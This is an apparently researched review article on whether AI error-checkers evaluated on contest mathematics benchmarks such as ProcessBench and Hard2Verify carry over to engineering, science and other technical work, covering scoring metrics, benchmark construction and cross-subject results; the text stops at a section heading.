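# Does skill at finding errors in contest problems carry over to everyday technical work?

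## What it means for error-checking skill to transfer

AI models now check much of the work that other AI models produce, including proofs, calculations, papers and code. Researchers usually measure this skill by giving a model solutions to competition mathematics problems and counting how often it finds the mistakes. It is unclear how far those scores carry over to the checking that universities, engineering offices, laboratories and software teams need.

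Suppose a solution to an Olympiad-style problem has to find every prime number p for which p² + 2 is also prime. The only answer is 3, but the solution contains the line "every prime except 3 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3". A checker can reject that line without looking beyond the page, since 5 leaves remainder 2. Now suppose an engineer is working on a six-metre floor beam that carries 10 kilonewtons per metre. The engineer multiplies the load by the square of the span, divides by 12, and gets a largest bending moment of 30 kilonewton-metres. The arithmetic is right, but dividing by 12 assumes that the beam's ends cannot rotate, and the engineer hasn't stated that assumption. If the real connections let the ends turn freely, the divisor is 8 and the moment is 45 kilonewton-metres, 50% more than the engineer allowed for. To catch this, a checker has to notice the unstated assumption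 and then find out from the drawings whether it is true.

*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics and generative AI, makes a related distinction between bounded checks, which take less effort than producing the work, and unbounded checks, which require the checker to be mathematically competent. Comparing a contest answer with the known answer seems to be a bounded check. But the paper treats validating a proof as unbounded, so the distinction does not neatly separate mathematics from other work.

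AI checkers are in demand because of the volume of material to check. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) in *AI in Science* reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and much time spent verifying AI output. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 41% of the 637 respondents said their backlog had grown, and that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output. The survey recruited through online panels, which may have over-represented frequent users. The time spent checking is better evidence of a need for checkers than the backlog is, because testing a hypothesis often requires an experiment, which a checker that only reads text can't run. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) puts the validation of AI-generated ideas first among the questions facing policymakers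 and science funders.

Contest mathematics became the usual test for practical reasons. Most of its problems have a short, definite answer, which a program can compare with the known one by matching strings or symbols (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, *Hard2Verify*, 2025). The problems are already graded by difficulty, from school exercises to Olympiads, and language models can produce as many solutions with natural mistakes as researchers need. Methods for training checkers also developed in mathematics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, traces step-by-step scoring back to the field and identifies reliable labels for the steps as the central difficulty. A known final answer offers a simple way around this, because a model can finish the solution many times from a given step and the step can be scored by how often the model reaches the right answer.

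### Kinds of checker

Here, a checker is any model used to assess another's work. The literature uses names for checkers loosely. Wu (2025) notes in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models, that "verifier" and "evaluator" can refer to the same thing. The important differences between checkers are what they output and how much of the work each output covers.

A critic describes in words what is wrong with a solution. For the beam, it might write that the divisor of 12 is for rigid ends, but the drawing shows a connection free to rotate. Researchers can train a critic or prompt a general language model to act as one. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution, and an outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole. A PRM might score the engineer's steps at 0.97, 0.95 and 0.41, but the reader would have to work out what is wrong with the last.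 Programs can easily use such scores, though. In best-of-N, a program generates N solutions and keeps the one the checker scores highest.

Pandit and colleagues object that process reward models (PRMs) measure whether a step could still lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step itself is correct. For a beam design with no known answer, it is hard even to say what leading to a correct final answer would mean.

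Using a PRM to find errors also requires a rule for turning its scores into verdicts. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) established the standard test, the first-error task, in which the checker must name the earliest wrong step in a solution or say that there is none. A PRM's answer is the first step that scores below some threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) fixes the threshold at 0.5, while *ProcessBench*, for one family of PRMs, uses the value that worked best on grade-school problems. A threshold that suits school arithmetic may be wrong for chemistry. A PRM can therefore lose accuracy in a new subject even though it still scores bad steps lower than good ones, and in that case a new threshold would recover much of the loss.

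A checker's age matters as much as its type. Many of the published results on PRMs concern models from 2024 and 2025 with around 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. A failure by one of those models is weak evidence about a large general model from late 2026 that reasons at length before giving its verdict.

### Three senses of transfer

Error-checking skill can transfer in three senses. Level transfer means a checker's accuracy stays about the same in the new setting. Rank transfer means whichever of two checkers is better in one setting is also better in the other. Training transfer means training on one kind of problem improves checking on another.

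Any of them can hold while the others fail. The table gives invented scores for two checkers that move from contest solutions to engineering calculations. Each score is the percentage of items that the checker judges correctly. The last column gives checker A's engineering score after further training on contest problems.

| What transfers | Checker A, contest → engineering | Checker B, contest → engineering | A on engineering after more contest training |
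|---|---|---|---|
| Rank only | 85 → 60 | 75 → 50 | 60 |
| Level only | 80 → 79 | 78 → 80 | 79 |
| Training only | 85 → 55 | 75 → 58 | 63 |

Different users need different kinds of transfer. A firm choosing between two products needs only their ranking to carry over. A firm deciding how many calculations a human must still reread needs the level of skill to carry over too. Training transfer matters to whoever builds the checker, because contest problems cost less to label than engineering calculations.

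They are also not wholly independent. If two checkers start far apart and both keep their levels, their order must hold too, so the "level only" row requires two checkers within a couple of points of each other, where picking the wrong one makes little difference. Training transfer is the easiest to misread because it concerns a change. A maths-trained checker that does well on chemistry may be built on a model that was just as good before the training. Finding out whether the training helped requires comparing the same model with and without it.

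Machine learning has a well-known case of rank transfer without level transfer. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%, but the order of the models hardly changed. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes from results like this that rankings in image recognition replicate, although raw scores do not. The essay warns against expecting as much from language models. Nobody outside the developers controls what each model trained on, so a weaker model may rank higher because its training was more relevant to the test. Adding an irrelevant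 model to a ranking that pools many tasks can also change the order of the others.

Evidence from language models is mixed. Papers usually report it as a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

- *SHELF* (2026), a test built from synthetic library records, ranked models at subject classification much as two collections of real records did, with correlations of about 0.88 and 0.78 in an early comparison.
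- *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that models moved six or seven places, on average, between tests of common sense and the practical tasks those tests are supposed to predict. The models listed there include several from 2022 and 2023.
- Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, report on a competition for AI agents in industrial maintenance. Between the public and the hidden test, the planning entries kept a correlation of 0.69 even though their scores dropped by 11.3 points. For the execution entries it was −0.13, but with 13 entries that figure is compatible with anything from a strong reversal to a moderate agreement.

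None of these models was checking anyone's work, but checkers' scores can drop sharply even within contest mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large PRM of early 2025, scored 78.3 on the first-error task in ProcessBench and 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, which uses recent Olympiad problems, mostly open-ended, and solutions from much stronger models. The ranking of checkers can also change. Two general models of 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B, scored 58.0 and 32.6 in ProcessBench when prompted as critics, but 2.5 and 16.0 in Hard2Verify. Some of that reversal may come from procedure, since the ProcessBench scores used a majority vote over eight attempts and the Hard2Verify scores used a single attempt. Because these differences appeared without a change of subject, a drop in a checker's score between contests and engineering could be explained by harder items as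 easily as by the new subject. A fair comparison has to hold difficulty steady or at least measure it.

### How papers score a checker

Suppose a checker reads 100 calculations, 10 of which contain an error. The base rate, the share of items that are flawed, is 10%. The checker flags 8 of the flawed calculations and 9 of the sound ones. Its recall, the share of flawed items it catches, is 8 out of 10. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 8 out of 17. Its false-alarm rate, the share of sound items it flags, is 9 out of 90, or 10%. Recall and the false-alarm rate describe how the checker treats flawed and sound items respectively. Precision also depends on the base rate and falls as errors get rarer, which matters most for published papers.

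For checkers that give scores, many papers report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that the checker scores a randomly chosen flawed item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC does not depend on any one threshold, a checker can have a high AUC and still give poor verdicts if its threshold is badly chosen.

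F1 causes the most confusion. The ordinary F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and for the checker above it comes to 0.59. First-error tests use the name for something else: the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, where a flawed solution counts only if the checker names the right step. Say that our checker found the right step in 6 of the 8 flawed calculations that it flagged. Its accuracies are then 0.60 and 0.90, and

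F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.90 / (0.60 + 0.90) = 0.72.

The same checker on the same calculations thus has an F1 of 0.59 or 0.72, depending on whose definition one follows.

The harmonic mean penalizes checkers that do much better on sound work than on flawed work, or the reverse. A checker that passes everything gets 1 on sound work and 0 on flawed work, which gives a plain average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0. Llama-3.3-70B came close to that in Hard2Verify, with a plain average of 49.4 and a harmonic mean of 2.5. Pandit and colleagues call the measure "Balanced F1" to distinguish it from ordinary F1, but *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still used the old name in September 2026. *MPBench* (2025), a test with images, averages two ordinary F1 scores and describes the ProcessBench measure as a "negative F1", which is not how Zheng and colleagues define it. Scores from different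 papers are therefore not comparable just because both are called F1. The meaning of "positive" also varies. In Hard2Verify, the true positive rate is accuracy on correct work, whereas a reader thinking of error detection would expect it to be accuracy on flawed work.

A single accuracy figure can hide whether a checker mostly accepts bad work or rejects good work. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general model from 2025, mark short science answers against checklists. It was wrong on 4.7% of the checklist points overall, but it credited 10.4% of the points that the answers lacked and refused only 0.1% of those they contained, so nearly all its mistakes let bad work through. Zhu also shows why a checker's quality cannot be judged from its verdicts without correct labels to compare them with. In simulation, one popular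 reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 at the same error rate, depending only on how varied the answers were.

### Everyday technical work

Everyday technical work here means work that people produce in a technical job or degree and that others then rely on: university coursework, engineering calculations, reasoning about chemicals and materials, research papers, and changes to the code of real projects. It is not necessarily easier than a contest problem, and it can be hard to check even when the mathematics is as simple as the beam formula. Much of it is prose. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined how 1,819 academic scientists use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

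Six things change between a contest solution and work of this sort.

1. The subject changes, and a checker that knows number theory may not know enough mechanics or biology to see that a step is wrong.
2. The work gets longer: solutions in ProcessBench average between five and nine steps, while a research paper can run to dozens of pages.
3. The answer key, the reference answer against which someone marks a solution, may be missing or doubtful; *HLE-Verified* (2026), a re-examination of the expert-written test Humanity's Last Exam, classes roughly three-quarters of the engineering answers it reports on as uncertain, whereas in mathematics nearly all came out as plainly right or plainly wrong.
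4. Errors may depend on facts outside the text, which is why the method in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) looks things up before it repairs anything.
5. Errors become rarer, since about two-thirds of the solutions in ProcessBench contain one and finished professional work, one hopes, does much better.
6. The standard of success shifts from a correct answer to something a person has to accept, such as a design that is safe enough to build or a code change that a project's maintainers will merge.

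## How contest-based tests of error detection work

Comparisons of a checker's work on contest problems with its work elsewhere usually start with ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2024. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, each labeled with the position of its first error, or −1 if it has none. The problems come from four public collections. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, supplies 400 of the solutions. MATH, a set of school competition problems, supplies 1,000. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which are harder than MATH, supply 1,000 each.

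### Building ProcessBench

Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. Zheng and colleagues left the weakest out of the two hardest sets. From each set, they picked equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

The label is a step number, so the division into steps matters. Some language models give every line of algebra its own paragraph, while others put a whole argument in one. Zheng and colleagues removed the solutions' line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model from 2024, insert new ones so that each paragraph held a complete piece of reasoning. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the team discarded those whose final answer had changed.

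The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and had passed an entrance test. They still hesitated over verdicts when they weren't sure how to solve the problem themselves, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth read it, until three had given the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because five annotators could not produce three matching verdicts.

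In one of the examples that survived, the task is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small Qwen model's solution begins as follows.

- Step 0: cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: cos(−θ) = cos θ, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The label is 2 because the identity in step 2 is wrong: cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The solution needed the identity cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives n = 152. Step 3 correctly applies a true fact about cosine, but to a quantity that should not be there. Whether such a step counts as right or wrong is debatable, which is why the task in ProcessBench is to find only the first error. A checker that answers 3 gets no credit, even though it detected that the solution fails. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model of late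 2024, found the error by testing θ = 30°, since cos 30° and cos 150° have opposite signs.

### Right answers with flawed steps

Zheng and colleagues balanced the solutions by final answer, but the annotators' verdicts were far from balanced. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the annotators found a flawed step in 3.5% for GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, or 521 of the 1,700 overall. Someone who marked all of ProcessBench by comparing final answers with the key would pass these 521, nearly a quarter of all the flawed solutions.

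Flawed steps that still lead to correct answers are a problem for training as well as marking. Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model (PRM), was trained on step labels that a program derived from known final answers. If half the correct answers to Olympiad problems follow a flawed step, training on such labels will often reward bad reasoning.

These percentages describe open models of 2024, however, and a flawed step does not always undermine the argument for the answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions by three much stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained an error. The argument for the answer failed in only two of these. The rest had errors in side remarks, in calculations that did not affect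 the conclusion, or in attempts that the model abandoned or repaired. Better models probably explain only part of the lower figure, because the study did not count a missing justification as an error, whereas ProcessBench can.

Most errors that don't change the answer are harmless to an engineer who needs only that one number. They matter more if the engineer copies the derivation into a spreadsheet and changes the inputs, because the same errors may then make the result wrong.

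### Scores since 2024

The scores that came out with ProcessBench are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives F1 on the first-error task.

| Checker (2024 or earlier) | Kind | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | PRM, labels derived from final answers | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, human labels for each step | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
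| GPT-4o | General model prompted as a critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning model prompted as a critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Math-Shepherd's score fell by half from grade-school to Olympiad problems, while o1-mini's fell by about a tenth. Of the two PRMs, the one trained on human labels scored higher, but they were built on different models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Even o1-mini had trouble with the hardest errors. *GPRM* (2026) reports that it accepted 91.7% of the correct solutions to Omni-MATH problems but identified the right step in only 74.8% of the flawed ones.

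A year later ProcessBench had become too easy as a test of whether a checker can tell that a solution contains an error. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested three large reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3-Max-Preview and gpt-oss-120b. They scored between 92.9 and 94.2 when they only had to detect an error, and between 79.3 and 80.3 when they had to name the exact step. These scores aren't comparable with o1-mini's 87.9, because Wu and colleagues compute F1 from precision and recall on the sound solutions. They attribute the high detection scores to the age of the solutions, which came from models that do not reason at length and so make more elementary mistakes.

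The labels may account for some of the remaining shortfall. Counting a neighbouring step as correct raises gpt-oss-120b's score from 80.3 to 86.6, so about a third of its gap to a perfect score comes from answers that are one step off.

Papers from 2026 add little about the strongest models. The GPRM comparison, from November, still uses GPT-4o and o1-mini as its proprietary models. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested current models but left out ProcessBench because its solutions are too short. ProcessBench can still show that one small trained checker is better than another. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), for example, PRMs trained with two existing kinds of automatic label averaged 27.7 and 36.6. However, ProcessBench provides little evidence about which of two strong general models to trust.

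### Hard2Verify and under-justified claims

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify in October 2025 to test checkers on harder work. They took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions as a contestant would, without web search or code. Removing badly formatted solutions left 200, with 1,860 steps in total. Labelling them took over 500 hours, and each set of labels went through three rounds of review.

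The marking is stricter than in ProcessBench. A step that relies on a lemma gets no credit unless the solution states the lemma properly and supports it. Any step that builds on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong, so step 3 of the cosine solution would fail along with step 2. Under these rules, 780 of the steps, or 42%, are wrong. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions are free of errors.

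Because every step has a label, the same solutions can test whether a checker judges each step correctly and whether it finds the first error. For the first-error task, Pandit and colleagues asked some checkers directly for the number of the first wrong step, and also inferred it from the checker's verdicts on all the steps. The scores below use the same F1 as ProcessBench.

| General model (2025), prompted as a critic | Judging every step | First error, asked directly | First error, from step verdicts |
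|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| o4-mini | 68.1 | 57.6 | 53.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 21.3 | 11.9 |

The wording of the request can be enough to change how models rank. o4-mini beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by five points when the models are asked directly, but loses by nine when they are asked for a verdict on each step. A comparison of rankings in mathematics and another field therefore has to use the same procedure in both, because a change in procedure alone could reverse a ranking.

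Weak checkers fail on Hard2Verify mainly by approving almost everything. Pandit and colleagues examined Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model from ByteDance, and found that it accepted claims the solutions had not justified. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and handled only one, leaving out numbers whose whole part is even and whose fractional part is below a third. The human annotators caught both errors, but Seed-OSS-36B missed them. Neither step contains an obviously false statement, so the checker has to notice what is missing. The same is true of the beam calculation that assumed rigid ends, although there the missing fact is in the drawings.

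Hard2Verify still separates the models of 2026, though the choice of prompt seems to affect their scores. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with the original prompt, and it scored 85.3 for judging every step, about the same as GPT-5 the year before. With their own prompt, which asks for a list of defects and their severity, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5, each with a margin of error of three or four points. The new prompt is a likelier explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro's low score than a decline in skill, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 83.1. About 81% of the steps that Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged were wrong, but it flagged only 57% of the wrong steps, perhaps because it listed only the most serious problems.

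More checking recovers many of the missed errors. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored between 67 and 69 separately, and 82.3 after debating one another's findings. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each solution and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught around 90% of the wrong steps, though the number of false alarms grows with every run. Majority voting works poorly because different attempts tend to find different errors. When Wang and colleagues tried it, their panels caught only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps. A score from a single attempt can therefore understate what a model would catch if a firm paid for several.

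### The right step for the wrong reason

ProcessBench and Hard2Verify both score a checker on where it locates an error, not on its explanation. While developing SCRIT, a method by which a model trains itself to criticise solutions, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a critic can name the labelled step without understanding the mistake. They give three cases in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*.

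- In a problem about counting handshakes, the critic correctly picked out step 2. Its correction then arrived at 22 handshakes, when the answer is 12.
- In a geometry problem about a triangle with perpendicular medians, it picked the labelled step 4 but gave contradictory feedback and missed the real fault, a misuse of Pythagoras' theorem.
- In a problem on a finite geometric series, it objected to the right step, misread what was wrong with the calculation, and ended with the incorrect value 2047/2048.

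All three would earn full marks on the first-error task. In the beam example, a critic could also earn full marks by flagging the line that divides by 12 but wrongly claiming that the engineer had added up the load incorrectly. The engineer would then recheck a correct load and might leave the divisor unchanged.

Three cases can't establish how often a critic locates an error but misunderstands it, but Tang and colleagues also changed the scoring in a way that gives some indication. They gave credit only if the critic's correction led to the right answer, while allowing its chosen step to be one off from the label. Under this rule, o1-mini's score fell from 93.2 to 88.0 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and from 82.4 to 38.6 on the Omni-MATH part. The Omni-MATH drop overstates how often o1-mini misunderstood the error, because correcting a solution to an Olympiad problem requires solving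 the problem, and a critic may understand exactly why a step fails without knowing how to finish. The explanation therefore needs to be marked separately from the correction, which requires labels that record what each error is. Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge that locating an error is only a proxy for identifying it.

### What the construction filters out

The 30% of solutions that ProcessBench discarded because annotators disagreed were probably not typical. Among the Omni-MATH solutions it kept, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed ones, compared with 80.1% of the error-free ones. Flawed solutions to hard problems caused the most disagreement, so they were presumably the most likely to be discarded. Zheng and colleagues warn that the discarded items may include especially hard problems and so bias the set.

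Annotators can disagree about whether a solution contains an error or about where the error is, and the ProcessBench rule treats the two alike. Yeadon and colleagues measured them separately in a pilot study in which six annotators marked 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as agreement. If mathematicians disagree in a similar way, many of the solutions missing from ProcessBench are ones that all the annotators thought were wrong. Their absence would then matter less to a reader who only needs a warning that a solution contains an error.

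Leaving out disputed cases is more of a problem, because a working engineer or reviewer still has to decide them. Suppose a checker agrees with a firm's eventual decision in 90% of clear cases and 60% of disputed ones. It would score 90% on a test made only of clear cases. If 30% of the firm's cases are disputed, the checker's accuracy at work would be 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81%. These numbers are invented, but any checker that does worse on disputed cases will score higher on a test that leaves them out than on one that includes them.

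Other tests remove disputes in different ways. In Hard2Verify, reviewers settled the verdict on each step, and a strict rule set how much justification was enough. Workplaces rarely have such a rule, so one reviewer may accept a step as standard practice while another wants it written out. Barkallah and colleagues also built a test from the reports of mathematicians who had refereed research-level proofs by AI systems. Of the 39 proofs, they dropped all those from one error-ridden system and kept only the 16 others on which every referee had reached the same overall verdict.

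Most ill-posed questions are removed earlier, because contest organisers check their problems and the collections come with answers. ProcessBench also excludes solutions whose final answer differs from the key even though the annotators found no error in them. These came to less than 1%, but they are a natural place to look for errors in the key. The losses are larger in physics, where Yeadon and colleagues dropped 11 of 90 questions while labelling solutions to them. Some were self-contradictory, and others had more than one defensible answer. One of the latter used Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a metal part to the number of load cycles it survives. The reference answer assumed a limit of ten million cycles, but one million is equally standard. An engineer who met that question at work would have to ask which limit applied.

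Contest problems rarely have missing data, since a fair problem contains everything a contestant needs. Pandit and colleagues also excluded problems that depend on an image. ProcessBench counts unwarranted assumptions and missing conditions as errors, so checkers get some practice at noticing them, but the problem statement settles whether an assumption is allowed. The first-error task also doesn't let a checker answer that it lacks the information to decide. That would be the correct answer for the beam calculation until somebody looked at the drawings, and a checker limited to a step number or −1 would have to guess.

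## Checkers trained on mathematics and used in other subjects

The process reward models (PRMs) that scored well on ProcessBench were trained on mathematics solutions with labelled steps, because few other subjects had many step labels. To test whether this training transfers to subjects such as physics or law, researchers have mostly measured whether a PRM helps to pick out correct answers. This test is indirect, but it requires only an answer key for the new subject, not step labels.

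### From step scores to a vote

Suppose we revise the beam problem to specify that the ends of the beam turn freely, so the right answer is 45 kilonewton-metres. A model writes five solutions, three of which divide by 12 in the last step and get 30. A PRM scores every step, and a program takes the lowest step score in each solution as that solution's overall score.

| Solution | Answer | Step scores | Lowest score |
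|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.97, 0.95, 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.96, 0.90, 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.93, 0.35, 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 45 | 0.95, 0.92, 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.91, 0.74, 0.83 | 0.74 |

A plain majority vote picks 30, by three solutions to two. Weighted majority voting adds up the scores behind each answer, so 30 gets 0.41 + 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.98, while 45 gets 0.88 + 0.74 = 1.62 and wins. Best-of-N would keep solution 4 and reach the same answer. Each solution is scored by its lowest-scoring step because one wrong step can ruin a solution, however good the others are. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also tried the average and last step scores, and the lowest worked best.

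The checker's contribution is the difference in accuracy between the weighted vote and the plain one. If a checker gave every solution the same score, the difference would be zero. But a checker can improve the vote without locating any errors. In solution 3, the PRM gives its lowest score to the second step when the mistake is in the third, and the vote still produces the right answer. A gain in voting therefore shows that a checker tends to score better solutions higher, which is a weaker skill than the first-error task requires.

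Voting also needs answers that a program can count, so the tests use multiple-choice questions. Two engineers who design the same floor will rarely produce identical designs, so a program could not count them as votes for the same answer.

### From mathematics to law

Zeng and colleagues took about 150 questions from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model from 2024, wrote the solutions, and the team used each PRM to weight a vote among 16 solutions per question. The table shows the accuracy of an unweighted vote and how many percentage points each of three PRMs added. Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM were trained only on mathematics, while VersaPRM, the team's own checker, was trained on all 14 subjects.

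| Subject | Plain vote (%) | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +1.73 | +4.80 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +3.34 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +1.46 | +2.00 | +7.46 |
| Engineering | 51.67 | −0.60 | +1.46 | +3.60 |
| Computer science | 55.80 | +0.27 | +0.33 | +2.80 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.00 | +0.31 | +4.62 |
| Law | 35.93 | +1.31 | +0.35 | +7.93 |
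| All except mathematics | 56.61 | +0.40 | +0.71 | +3.68 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had learned from human step labels, added nearly five points in mathematics and almost nothing in biology or law. (The paper's abstract gives its gain in law as 1.3%, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to Math-Shepherd.)

Transfer is clearest in physics, where all five maths-trained PRMs that Zeng and colleagues tested added between 2.27 and 3.34 points. In engineering, the same five changed scores by between −1.00 and +1.46 points. With 150 questions, 1.46 points is about two questions, so these results give little reason to think that mathematics training helps a checker with engineering.

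Gains like these depend on how much room for improvement the plain vote leaves, since no checker can change the result when all 16 solutions to a question are right or all are wrong. In biology, the plain vote was already right three times out of four, but VersaPRM still gained 4.62 points from the same solutions, so a lack of room doesn't explain why the maths-trained PRMs gained little there. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's gain was 74% of VersaPRM's in mathematics, 46% in physics, 41% in engineering, 27% in chemistry, 12% in computer science, 7% in biology and 4% in law. Its gains therefore decline outside mathematics even after allowing for the room for improvement in each subject, although the engineering figure is based on a handful of questions.

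The kinds of errors in the solutions may explain much of this pattern. For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label the errors in model-written solutions to MMLU-Pro questions from four sciences. Calculation errors made up 46.5% of errors in chemistry and 18.4% in physics, but only 4.7% in biology and 3.0% in computer science. Wrong outside knowledge accounted for 43.5% of errors in biology and 27.1% in computer science, compared with 19.6% in physics and 13.0% in chemistry. Mathematics training therefore helped in the two subjects with larger shares of calculation errors and smaller shares of knowledge errors. Four subjects are too few to settle the question, and chemistry, which has by far the largest share of calculation errors, did not show the largest gain.

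A PRM's base model also matters. Zeng and colleagues trained a Llama model on PRM800K, the human step labels also used to train Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. It gained less than the Qwen checker in mathematics (3.00 points against 4.80) but more in the other subjects combined (1.10 against 0.71). The Qwen checker was built on a model specialised in mathematics, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that such models know too little about other subjects.

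### Training on many subjects

To train VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues needed step labels in all 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 84,098 solutions to 5,750 questions, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B labeled them by looking for the first bad step in each. The researchers checked 90 of the solutions by hand. They agreed with 83% of the verdicts that a solution was sound and 70% of the verdicts that it was flawed, which suggests that about 75% of the labels are right.

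The labelling model had the right answer to every question, along with definitions of good and bad steps. When Zeng and colleagues took both away, agreement on the supposedly sound solutions fell from 83% to 7%. They did not remove the two separately, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the missing answers. A firm labelling its own calculations this way would probably need trusted answers first.

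Even with a quarter of its labels wrong, VersaPRM beat the maths-trained PRMs in every subject, including mathematics. It had an advantage because its training and test questions both came from MMLU-Pro, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions to both. It might have learned how that model tends to go wrong on those questions rather than how to judge reasoning. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training one PRM on only the mathematics questions in their data and another on an equally large random mixture of subjects. The mixture gave better results both in mathematics and outside it, so familiarity with the format does not fully explain VersaPRM's lead. But the mixture included every subject in the test, so the experiment does not show how well a checker would do in a subject it has never seen.

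In another experiment, the researchers trained one version of VersaPRM from plain Llama-3.1-8B and another from the Llama model already trained on PRM800K. The earlier mathematics training improved results in mathematics but made little difference in the other subjects. Someone who already has labels from many subjects apparently gains little outside mathematics by adding contest labels.

The difference between the checkers is clearer in best-of-N, where the checker picks one solution, because a single badly scored solution can decide the outcome. The maths-trained PRMs did no better than a plain vote in either the sciences or the humanities. VersaPRM did better than the plain vote in both.

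These small checkers were tested on the work of a small model, and stronger models make different mistakes. Zeng and colleagues ran one test on the law questions with DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from early 2025. VersaPRM still improved the model's answers slightly, and by more than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM did. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one subject.

### Judging whether one step follows from the last

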